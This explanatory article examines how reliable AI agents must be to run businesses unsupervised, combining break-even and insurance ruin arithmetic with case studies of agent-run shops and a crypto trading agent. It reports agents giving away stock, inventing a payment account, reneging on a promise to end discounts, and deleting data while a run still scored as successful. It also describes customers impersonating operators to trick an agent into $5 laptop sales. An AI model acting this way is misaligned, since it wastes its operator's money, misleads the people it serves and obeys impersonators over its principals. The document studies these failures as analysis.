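# Rare large losses and how reliable an AI agent must be to run a business unsupervised

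## What does it mean for an AI agent to run a business unsupervised?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as email, a web browser and a bank account. Since 2025 a few companies have given agents small businesses to run, including office vending machines, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agents choose stock, set prices, deal with suppliers and hire staff. Whether an agent could do this unsupervised depends partly on its commercial skill and partly on how well it avoids rare large losses, because a shop that makes a few hundred dollars in a good week can lose months of profit on one bad contract.

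### What a business-running agent consists of

The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, is one example. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems by having them run real businesses, signed a three-year lease on the premises and put an agent named Luna in charge, with a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access. Luna's task was to set up a shop there and run it profitably, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Labs is the operator, meaning the person or company that deploys the agent, supplies its capital and is responsible for what it does.

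Luna runs on a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model on its own takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into a shop manager by building scaffolding around it, which consists of prompts, tools, memory and procedures. A program sends the model its instructions, its notes and the latest messages. The model then writes an action, such as an email to a wholesaler. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle starts again.

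The instructions can be short. In *Project Vend*, the best-known trial of this kind, Anthropic told the agent in its prompt that it owned a vending machine, should generate profits, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Giving the agent a memory takes more engineering. A shop's full history soon exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once, so the agent has to keep notes, including any rules it sets for itself, and these affect its later decisions only if it looks them up.

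Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote 13 days after the shop opened, lists the tools: a bank account, systems for purchasing, inventory and sales data, email, Slack, a phone line, the website, and control over hiring and schedules.

Luna, the AI agent that runs a store in San Francisco, needs people for the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described attendants who greet customers and restock shelves while the agent handles hiring, inventory, pricing and vendors. Similarly, at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, oversees almost everything except brewing and serving coffee, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Robots may eventually take over some of the physical work. Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test*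 (2026) describes a livestreamed demonstration with tasks from stocking shelves to preparing food. For now, people still work on site, so "unsupervised" can only mean that nobody checks the agent's decisions.

### Three degrees of supervision

Suppose an email offers Luna $8,000 of candles at a steep discount, with payment in advance, and the seller is a fraud.

Under prior approval, Luna drafts the order and a person at Andon Labs reads it before any money moves, so the fraud works only if it fools both of them. Under later intervention, Luna pays on its own authority. Someone who checks the accounts a few days later may notice the payment, call the bank, and top up the shop's balance if the bank cannot recover the money. Under unsupervised operation, no person approves decisions before they take effect or steps in to reverse them. The $8,000 is lost, and Luna keeps trading with what remains.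 If the same seller writes again the next week, no person is there to block a second payment.

Real shops mix these arrangements from one decision to the next. In its post, Luna described approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards with no human sign-off, but turning to "the Board" at Andon Labs when a checkout tool broke. People were much more involved in dismissing an employee. As Stan recounts it, a worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Weighty decisions are the ones that matter for rare large losses, and in this case at least, people were involved in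 them.

Accounts conflict on how much Luna decides alone. According to its post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, but a language model's description of its own autonomy is weak evidence. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who concluded that humans still "rubber stamp" the agent's decisions. It also quotes a clerk who told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store".

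In most published trials called "autonomous", people can still intervene later. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes its businesses as having no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Yet Andon Labs was watching when the Stockholm agent set a barista's pay. The company's Hanna Petersson thought the salary was a good one, and said that otherwise "we would have stepped in" (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that in the later phase of the office-shop trial, the agent could not pay for anything without first checking with a person. Staff also talked it out of an illegal contract.

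The operators have sensible reasons for this. Someone has to be the legal employer, and Andon Labs formally employs every worker at its San Francisco shop on guaranteed pay, so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Tools also break in ways the agent cannot repair. The trials are meant to produce knowledge, and PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs does not regard the store as a commercial venture and wants to expose failures before others deploy such agents without oversight. The operators would learn little if they approved every decision, but they still need to step in when the agent would otherwise harm employees or suppliers.

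When a person stops a bad contract, the loss never reaches the accounts, so the trial understates what unsupervised operation would cost. The trial is also biased in the other direction, because many of the office shop's customers were Anthropic employees doing their best to trick the agent, and an ordinary shop would presumably have fewer customers like that.

Running a business with no human in reserve is still mostly an ambition, but companies are pursuing it. On its investor's website (Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*), Andon Labs advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". In September 2026 it opened a waitlist for Pion, an agent designed to run any company fully autonomously, with access to email, phone and banking. After Mona sent "EMERGENCY" emails to the café's suppliers, however, Willison (2026) argued in *Our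 AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that operators should keep a person in the loop for actions that affect other people.

### Margin, tail loss and reliability

Margin is what a sale or a month of trading leaves after its costs. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna described the usual retail model, in which a shop buys wholesale, sells at a higher price, and uses the difference to cover rent and operating costs, hopefully with some profit left over. If a shop buys a candle for $12 and sells it for $20, rent, wages and the cost of running the AI come out of the $8 difference, and what remains may be well under a dollar.

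A tail loss is a rare loss that is large compared with the usual margin. The name comes from statistics. On a chart of a business's daily results, most days bunch together in the middle and the few extreme ones lie far out in the tail. An $8,000 fraud would be minor for a supermarket chain, but it would wipe out eight months of profit for a shop that clears $1,000 a month.

Many blunders cost too little to count as tail losses. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that called for fresh ones. A bank balance can also fall without a tail loss. A few weeks after opening, the café had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, but much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs.

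A business can also fail through steady poor trading, without any dramatic error. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the café was logging fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the takings. A rough way to distinguish steady poor trading from a rare large loss is to remove the single worst event from the accounts. If the business would then have made money, the rare loss caused the failure. If it would still have lost money, protecting it against rare disasters will not make it profitable.

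Reliability means how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, and how bad its failures are, as distinct from its average success rate. The definition follows Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who drew its four parts from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are very costly. In a shop the parts look like this:

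- A consistent agent treats the same refund request the same way each time. An inconsistent one might approve it on three attempts out of five.
- A robust agent copes when a customer rewords a request or a supplier's website changes its date format.
- A predictable agent has a fair idea of when it is likely to be wrong, so it can stop and ask. (In unsupervised operation there is nobody to ask, which removes much of the benefit.)
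- An agent with bounded severity does limited damage when it does fail.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave severity out of their overall reliability score. They call violations of safety constraints a "tail phenomenon" and point out that averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. If such an agent made 30 decisions a day, it would cause catastrophic harm about twice a week.

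### The argument and the rival claim

The case against unsupervised operation, in its simplest form, is this:

1. A business makes many decisions at thin margins.
2. Some errors cost far more than a normal decision earns.
3. Without supervision, nobody catches those errors in time.
4. Agents still make such errors too often.
5. So good average performance does not suffice for running a business unsupervised.

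Thin margins and outsized errors are facts of commerce, including in shops with human managers. Almost by definition, nobody catches an unsupervised agent's errors, although software limits on spending might catch some. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4, particularly what counts as "too often". The natural measure is the break-even error rate, the frequency of a given costly error at which expected profit falls to zero.

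There is decent evidence that agents still make mistakes with money. Rabanser and colleagues tested models on simulated airline customer service, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common type of violation across all of them. Severe violations were rare, though, and a wrong refund on one ticket is rarely a large loss. Rabanser and colleagues argue more broadly that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work before anything happens. The same agent may be unacceptable as an autonomous system, where its output is the final action.

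The opposing view is that agents are quickly becoming more competent and making fewer errors, and that they need only match people at lower cost. Anthropic made a similar argument even after its shopkeeping agent lost money in a first trial, writing that AI "won't have to be perfect to be adopted". The later phase gave some support to that optimism. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, though Anthropic still described the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" as wide. In June 2026 Petersson told Lichtenberg, speaking of the vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He thought an AI-run business like Walmart was perhaps two years away. Petersson is not neutral, because his company builds these agents, but he has also watched more AI-run shops than almost anyone. One of the company's agents had trouble buying supplies for attendees of the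 conference where he made these remarks. It lost track of several orders while handling dozens of simultaneous requests, then ordered everything the night before.

The rival claim is hard to dismiss because it compares the agent with human managers, who fall for frauds, sign bad leases and sometimes steal. No owner demands a manager who could never make a ruinous mistake. If an agent costs $3,000 a month less than the manager it replaces, the owner saves $36,000 a year and would still come out ahead after one extra $20,000 disaster every year. This holds only if there is a limit to how much a disaster can cost and the agent is cheap to run. It has not been cheap at Andon Market, where an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found revenue lagging far behind the cost of running the model.

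It also requires the rare, expensive errors to decline along with the common ones. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but no current model is close to that on realistic tasks. Without perfect accuracy, two agents with the same success rate can still differ a great deal, because one may fail only on a known set of tasks while the other may fail on any task. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy climbed, but violations became markedly less frequent in the newest models. Of everything they measured, violations are the closest to the errors that would ruin a shop, so the study supports the rival claim more than its main finding suggests. It is hard to say how much more, because the customer-service test had 26 tasks and the basic protocol ran each one five times. That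 makes 130 attempts per model, far too few to measure an error that occurs once in a thousand attempts.

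## How can one error cancel months of profit?

Suppose an agent runs a small shop and makes 1,000 decisions a month about restocking, prices, refunds and invoices. After rent, wages and the cost of running the model, each decision earns 50 cents on average, so a month without serious mistakes earns $500. One kind of error, such as prepaying a fake supplier, costs $3,000, or six months' profit. For now, assume that every decision carries the same small chance of this error and that nothing else goes wrong.

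### The break-even error rate

Call the average margin per decision m, the cost of the error L, and the chance of the error on any one decision p. An average decision then earns m and loses p × L. Expected profit is zero when the two are equal:

p = m / L = $0.50 / $3,000 = 1 / 6,000

So the break-even error rate is one error in 6,000 decisions. (Strictly, a decision that goes wrong earns no margin either, which moves the answer to 1 in 6,001.)

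An agent that avoids the error on 99.9% of its decisions makes it about once a month. In an average month, the shop earns $500 before the error and loses $3,000 to it, so it ends about $2,500 down. To break even, the agent has to avoid the error on 99.983% of its decisions.

| Chance of the error per decision | Average monthly profit | Chance of at least one error in a month | Chance of at least one error in a year |
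|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −$2,500 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 6,000 | $0 | 15% | 86% |
| 1 in 12,000 | $250 | 8% | 63% |
| 1 in 60,000 | $450 | 2% | 18% |

The margin matters as much as the size of the loss. If the cost of running the model rises by 25 cents a decision, m halves and the break-even error rate drops to 1 in 12,000, even though the agent's own error rate hasn't changed. On days when running the model costs more than the business takes in, as often happened at the Stockholm café, m is negative and even an agent that makes no errors loses money.

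A real shop faces many kinds of error, and their expected costs add up. Suppose the agent makes a $30 mistake once in 200 decisions, a $3,000 mistake once in 12,000, and a $30,000 mistake once in 300,000. These cost an average of 15, 25 and 10 cents per decision, which together equal the entire 50-cent margin. An operator who looked at only one of them would probably find it tolerable.

### Why a positive average is not enough

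Suppose a better model makes the $3,000 error only once in 12,000 decisions. Errors then cost $250 a month on average and the shop keeps the other $250, so the business looks viable.

Whether the shop survives depends on how much money it starts with. If it opens with $2,000 and each clean decision adds 50 cents, it needs 2,000 clean decisions, or two months of trading, to reach the $3,000 that one error costs. Any error before then ruins it, meaning that the loss uses up its capital and it has to stop trading.

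The chance of that follows from a short calculation. One decision is free of the error with probability 1 − p. If decisions are independent, n decisions in a row are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1/12,000 and n = 2,000, this comes to about 15%. If an operator opened a hundred of these shops, about fifteen would fail within two months, even though the average shop was profitable. The operator could pool the losses across all hundred, as an insurer does, but someone with only one shop could not.

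An extra $1,000 at the start would help a lot. With $3,000, the shop can absorb one error at any time, and it fails in the first two months only if it makes two errors, which has about a 1.2% chance of happening. The extra capital works so well because every loss in the example is exactly $3,000, so the operator knows how much to hold.

A few good months are poor evidence that an agent is reliable enough. By the same formula, an agent at the break-even error rate of 1 in 6,000 has a 72% chance of getting through two months without the error and showing a $500 profit in each. Even the 99.9% agent, which loses $2,500 in an average month, has a 37% chance of getting through a month without the error.

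Improvements in reliability also look smaller than they are. Moving from 1 error in 6,000 decisions to 1 in 12,000 raises the success rate per decision only from 99.983% to 99.992%, but it doubles the average time between errors from six months to twelve. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point about long tasks in general. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all t steps succeed with probability p^t, so when p is already high, a small increase in it greatly lengthens the task a model can finish.

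### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that the outcomes of successive decisions are independent. In a shop, this can easily be false. A fraudster who succeeds once will try again, and a false entry in the agent's notes can mislead it every time it looks up that entry.

In research on AI agents, a wrong step is sometimes followed by more errors than independence would predict, and sometimes by fewer. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs on coding, computer-use and scientific tasks. A step was about 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong if it followed a wrong step than if it followed a correct one. Part of this difference may arise because most steps go badly on hard tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) raises that caveat about most of the evidence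 in this area, but also cites an experiment that avoids the problem, in which researchers planted wrong outputs in a model's history and its later accuracy fell.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar pattern for some models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have succeeded on about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%.

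By contrast, *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software subtasks. On the 20-subtask chains, the success rate was 33 percentage points higher than it would be if errors were independent. Some of that gap may come from the test's design. There were few links between subtasks, and the typical successful run on a 20-subtask chain needed only 14 calls, so completing a chain was probably easier than completing 20 separate subtasks.

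*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of this literature, concludes that treating errors as independent is a useful null model, but that nobody has confirmed it as a law. It cites simulated vending businesses in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed, and these rarely recovered.

For the invented shop, dependence between errors doesn't change the break-even rate. If the agent makes one $3,000 error per 12,000 decisions over the long run, errors cost an average of $250 a month whether or not they are related. But dependence does change the risk of ruin. Suppose errors come in threes, because a fraudster who succeeds once collects twice more within days, and such an episode occurs once in 36,000 decisions. The average cost is the same, but a shop with $2,000 is safer. One error would ruin it either way, and episodes are rarer than independent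 errors, so its chance of failing within two months drops from 15% to about 5%. A shop with $6,000 is much worse off. It fails if three errors occur within two months, and the chance of that rises from about 1 in 1,500 with independent errors to about 1 in 18 when a single episode brings all three.

The formula also assumes that p stays constant over time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. An agent with a constant failure rate has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. The shop with 1 error in 12,000 decisions has a half-life of about 8,300 decisions, or a little over eight months. Ord also calculated that an agent can complete tasks at a 99% success rate only if they are about one-seventieth as long as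 those it completes half the time, and that each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the length by ten.

Ord has since concluded that failure rates fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual evidence cannot settle whether they do, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same success curve as a falling rate. Zhao then analyzed repeated runs of the same task, which do provide evidence about whether the rate rises or falls. For five frontier models in an earlier METR release, the results were evidence against a constant or falling rate, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In a later release, the result depended on how the human completion times had been obtained.

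These tasks are also much shorter than running a shop for months. The direction would still matter a great deal to an operator, because if an agent makes more errors as its notes and commitments pile up, its first quarter will make it look safer than it is.

### The Cramér–Lundberg model of ruin

Two months is an arbitrary cut-off. An operator would also want to know the chance that the shop ever runs out of money, and insurance mathematics has a standard model for this. Like the shop, an insurer has steady income and occasional large losses. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced the model in 1903 and Harald Cramér generalised it in the 1930s, according to *Ruin probability for the quota share model with phase-type distributed claims* (2023).

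Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Risk theory* sets out the terms. With the shop's numbers filled in, they are:

- u, the initial capital: $2,000
- c, the steady income per month before losses: $500
- λ, the average number of losses per month: 1/12
- μ, the average size of a loss: $3,000
- ρ, the relative safety loading, equal to (c − λμ) / (λμ): here (500 − 250) / 250 = 1
- ψ(u), the probability that capital ever falls below zero

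Losses occur at random with a constant average frequency, and their sizes are independent of one another. The loading ρ is the proportion by which income exceeds expected losses, so a value of 1 means that income is twice expected losses.

If the sizes of the losses follow an exponential distribution, in which small losses are common and the chance of a larger one falls by a constant factor for each extra dollar, there is an exact answer:

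ψ(u) = 1/(1 + ρ) × e^(−ρu / (μ(1 + ρ)))

For the shop this becomes ½ × e^(−u/6,000). With $2,000 of capital, the chance of eventual ruin is about 36%. If every loss is exactly $3,000, as before, the chance is about 30%, and half of that risk falls in the first two months. The chance is well below 100% because the shop saves $250 a month on average, so if it survives the early months, it has usually built up enough to absorb later errors.

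In this version of the model, each additional $4,200 or so of capital halves the chance of ruin. With $12,000 the chance is about 7%, and with $24,000 it is below 1%. This is still a lot of money to set aside for a shop that earns $3,000 in an average year.

*Risk theory and premium principles*, lecture notes from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, gives the rule that ruin is certain unless income exceeds expected losses. In the model, the two are equal at the break-even rate of 1 error in 6,000, so the shop eventually fails however much capital it starts with. The shop has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the agent's error rate is below that, and the lower the rate, the less capital it needs.

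"Ruin" here is a technical term that only roughly matches insolvency. A real shop can borrow, delay paying suppliers, or get more money from its owner. The owner may also take profits out, which makes ruin more likely, but the model leaves this out.

### When losses are heavy-tailed

If losses follow an exponential distribution with an average of $3,000, only about 1 loss in 22,000 exceeds $30,000. That seems optimistic for an agent that can sign leases and promise refunds.

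Losses are heavy-tailed when their rare extremes are large enough to dominate the average. *Multivariate Subexponential Distributions and Their Applications* (Samorodnitsky and Sun, 2015) describes the broad class of distributions that mathematicians usually mean by the term. When two independent losses from such a distribution add up to more than some very large amount, one of them is almost always huge and the other ordinary. The same holds for longer series, so a company with such losses tends to fail through one enormous loss rather than a series of smaller ones.

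This changes what capital can do. For exponential losses, the chance of ruin falls exponentially as capital grows. For heavy-tailed losses, *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives a different formula, which holds approximately when capital is large:

ψ(u) ≈ λ/(c − λμ) × (the integral, from u upwards, of the chance that a loss exceeds z)

So the chance of ruin falls only as fast as the tail of the losses thins out. If the shop's average loss stays at $3,000 but the chance that a loss exceeds x dollars is 1/(1 + x/3,000)², about 1 loss in 120 exceeds $30,000. The formula for the chance of ruin with capital u then simplifies to 1/(1 + u/3,000), so doubling the capital only about halves the risk. With $24,000 of capital, the chance of ruin is about 11%, compared with below 1% for exponential losses. Reducing it to 1% takes about $300,000,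 compared with $23,500 for exponential losses.

The heavy-tailed shop can also look safer for a long time. Half of its losses are below about $1,240, compared with about $2,080 in the exponential case. An operator who had seen five or six losses would probably prefer the heavy-tailed record.

Agent-run shops have traded too little for anyone to estimate the distribution of their losses, but experience in insurance gives some reason for concern. *Sharp large deviation estimates for heavy-tailed extrema* (2025) notes that a single exceptionally large claim can dominate total losses, and that this is common in catastrophe, liability and operational risk insurance. Operational risk covers fraud and failed procedures, which resemble an agent's mistakes more closely than storms do. A small shop's losses are limited, though, because if the agent can commit at most $10,000, no single loss can exceed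 that amount.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

So far we have assumed that the shop stays the same size, making 1,000 decisions a month however much it has saved. Many businesses instead reinvest their profits and place larger orders, which increases both the profit from a good order and the loss from an error. For these businesses, it is better to measure gains and losses as percentages of capital.

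Suppose the shop's capital grows by 5% in an ordinary month, and in one month out of twelve, on average, an error halves it. The arithmetic mean adds up the monthly returns and divides by twelve:

(11 × 5% − 50%) / 12 = +0.4% a month

A business that reinvests its profits multiplies its monthly results rather than adding them. If it gains 5% in each of eleven months and loses 50% in one, it ends the year with 1.05^11 × 0.5 = 0.855 of its starting capital, a loss of 14.5%. The geometric mean, here the twelfth root of that product, is 0.987, or −1.3% a month, even though the arithmetic mean of the monthly results is a gain of about 0.4%.

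Both figures are correct. Over a large group of such shops, average capital after a year is about 5% higher. The third that avoid the error grow by 80% and pull the average up, while about two shops in three end the year smaller. If an owner has only one shop and keeps reinvesting, the business shrinks at the geometric rate in the long run.

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, build a general theory on this difference. They propose judging a gamble by how fast wealth grows over time, instead of by its average over many imagined outcomes. When gains and losses add, as in the shop that stays the same size, this gives ordinary expected profit, provided the shop survives. When they multiply, it means averaging the logarithm of wealth, which amounts to using the geometric mean. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* explains that Bernoulli had used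 the logarithm long before to describe how people value money, without the argument about time. Peters and Gell-Mann also argue that no theory of personal preferences is needed, which is a larger claim than the shop's arithmetic requires.

In the extreme case, one error takes everything. One of the numbers in the product is then zero, and so is the geometric mean, however good the other months were. Smaller stakes can turn a shrinking business into a growing one, even if the agent makes errors just as often. If the agent may risk only a fifth of the shop's money, ordinary months add 1%, the bad month takes 10%, and the typical year ends with a gain of 0.4%.

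### Where the argument weakens

The hypothetical shop has thin margins, faces a large loss that it cannot undo, and is equally exposed to that loss on every decision. Changing any of these conditions can greatly lower the reliability the agent needs.

The least realistic assumption is that every decision carries the same risk. Most of a shop's decisions, such as the price of a greeting card, cannot lose it $3,000. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 monthly decisions can, because they involve contracts or large payments. The shop still earns $500 a month, so it breaks even at one error per 120 of those decisions. Being right 99.2% of the time on a few recognisable decisions is much less demanding than being right 99.983% of the time on everything. But the dangerous decisions may not be recognisable in advance. If any incoming email can lead the agent to make a payment, then answering email is risky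 too, and fraudsters will look for the decisions that nobody classed as risky.

High margins also let a business tolerate more errors. A business that earns $20 per decision breaks even at one $3,000 error in every 150 decisions. With the 99.9% agent, it earns $20,000 a month, loses $3,000 to errors and keeps $17,000. For a business like that, the agent's average competence matters far more than rare errors of this size.

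Reversible errors cost less than their face value. If the bank or the supplier returns the money after nine errors out of ten, the average cost falls from $3,000 to $300 and the break-even rate rises to 1 in 600. The 99.9% agent would then make a profit of about $200 a month. But in unsupervised operation the agent has to notice the error itself, and in time. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents went on to complete the task after a first mistake only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of runs they never detected the mistake. If the shop's agent recovered the money from 30.5% of its errors, the break-even rate would move only from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 4,200. (The comparison is loose, because finishing a coding task is different from recovering a payment.)

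Wang and colleagues model how much recovery could help, using illustrative numbers. An agent starts without errors, has a 3% chance per step of making one, and then has a 5% chance per step of turning it into an irreversible failure. With no recovery, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without an irreversible failure. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of correcting an outstanding error, about 60% do. When they used a language model to examine 95 real failed runs, 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. This sample leaves out runs in which an agent recovered and avoided failure, so it understates how well agents recover.

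Some errors cannot be undone, however alert the agent is. A sent payment or a signed contract has effects outside the agent's own records, so restoring an earlier version of its memory does not undo them and may lead the agent to repeat the action. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation message duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. In a shop, that could mean paying the same invoice twice. Rahman and colleagues also describe a run in which the agent deleted the only copy of a long experiment to free disk space, but the run still scored as a success, so an operator who counted only completed tasks would have missed the error.

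The argument is also much weaker if the largest possible loss is small. If no error can cost more than $100, the shop breaks even at an error rate of 1 in 200, and the 99.9% agent loses $100 of its $500 monthly profit. But the limit has to cover all the losses that follow from one error. A cap of $100 per payment does little if the agent can make thirty payments to the same fraudster in a week.

A shop that is certain to fail may still be worth opening, at least for its owner. Suppose the owner of the 1-in-12,000 shop withdraws all profits each month and leaves only the original $2,000 in the business. The first error, which comes after a year on average, then ruins the shop. By then the owner has withdrawn about $6,000 and loses the $2,000, for a gain of about $4,000. If the owner has limited liability, the shop's creditors bear the remaining $1,000 of the loss. At the break-even rate of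 1 in 6,000, the owner still gains $1,000 on average, and the creditors lose $1,000.

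## Which single errors have cost business-running agents the most?

The largest published loss from a single transaction came in February 2026, when a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 but instead sent him cryptocurrency then priced at $441,000. Shopkeeping agents have made larger commitments. One accepted orders for goods that would have cost about $493,000 when its account held about $1,000, though it cancelled the orders after asking its operator for guidance. People could usually step in before a large error in the shops cost much, but nobody was in a position to do so when agents sent money from crypto wallets.

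The errors differ in how the money leaves, or would have left:

- **Giveaway:** the agent hands over goods or money for less than they cost, without anyone having to deceive it.
- **Fraud suffered:** someone gets goods, money or control of the business by deceiving the agent.
- **Fraud committed:** the agent takes or demands money to which the business has no right. (A court would also ask about intent, which is hard to establish for a language model.)
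- **Bad contract:** the agent agrees to terms that are illegal or that the business cannot afford.

Some cases fit more than one description. If a customer lied, it helps to ask whether the agent would have made the same mistake without the lie.

### Giveaways

In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could research products on the web, order stock by email, set prices at the checkout and bargain with customers on Slack. Andon Labs played the wholesaler and restocked the shelves.

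An employee jokingly asked the shop to stock a cube of tungsten, a metal about as dense as gold, and other employees then wanted metal cubes. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It bought a lot of them and priced them below what it had paid, which Anthropic identified as the cause of the steepest fall in the shop's net value. Apparently nobody stopped it. If a cube costs $80 and sells for $60, the loss cancels the profit on 40 cans of soda that earn 50 cents each.

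Discounts cost the shop money more gradually. Customers talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and it let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, though one of them pointed out that they made up "99%" of its customers, so almost everyone qualified. Claudius announced that it would eliminate discount codes but resumed offering them within days.

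None of these discounts was a rare large loss, but Claudius repeated the error after being corrected once. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. This error is closest to a giveaway, because a customer could take the goods without the shop being paid. The loss was probably small, since a payment to a nonexistent account fails and the customer is likely to mention it.

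The $493,000 commitment came from a different deployment. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies, with total sales of just over $14,000. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, launched a "Happy Hour" that priced everything at $1, including special orders. A customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu, and the agent added one to his order for $1.

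Someone then questioned whether the promotion was financially viable. The agent sent Andon Labs an urgent message saying the goods would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40 and an account balance of about $1,001. It asked whether to revise the orders and eventually cancelled them.

These orders came to about 490 times the shop's balance, but the shop could not have lost that much cash, because it had only $1,001 and a payment for a Cybertruck would have failed. Without supervision, the agent would more likely have spent its balance on the cheaper orders and left the other customers with unmet claims against the business. The owner would have lost about $1,000, and more if a court enforced a $1 truck sale, which seems doubtful.

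Lobstar Wilde had fewer people around it. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent and gave it a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana, access to trading systems, and an account on X. He told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers soon created a memecoin, a joke cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on attention, named it after the agent, and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent regularly sent small amounts of the coin to people who asked for help.

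One X user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 Solana coins for treatment. The agent meant to send him memecoins worth roughly $300. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* summarizes Pash's explanation of the error. An earlier session had crashed because a tool's name exceeded a character limit, which prevented the software from saving the agent's recent context. After the restart, the agent still had its notes and its habit of buying coins to give away, but it had no record that it already owned about 52 million of them. It bought a small amount, checked its balance, mistook the whole 52 million for the new purchase, and sent everything.

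The man's story was probably a lie, but it accounts for only about $300 of the loss. The rest came from a bookkeeping error, so the loss was mainly a giveaway.

The size of the agent's loss depends on how the coins are valued, and the agent had paid nothing for them. The $441,000 is the number of coins multiplied by the market price at the time. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for that many coins at once. The first figure is almost nine times the agent's original funding, and the second is about 80% of it.

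The error didn't ruin the agent. News of it drove up trading in the memecoin, which generated fees for the agent's wallet, and by the end of the weekend the wallet reportedly held more than $300,000. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. Blockchain records show what the recipient did with the coins but not whether the transfer was an accident, and the technical explanation comes from Pash alone. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives the same $441,000 figure, but it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it adds little.

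### Fraud suffered

The simplest frauds exploited the agent's poor memory of its own promises. According to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, an Anthropic employee got $200 out of Claudius by saying it had already promised a discount. People reviewed the agent's purchase requests at the time, but this didn't prevent the loss, which came from a sale.

Other frauds involved impersonating the people in charge of the agent. The chat software at one Andon Labs deployment showed the agent only users' names. Some customers copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and convinced the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No one ordered the laptops, because a person still had to complete each purchase. If a MacBook costs $1,000, selling one for $5 would have lost $995, nearly as much as the Happy Hour shop's entire balance.

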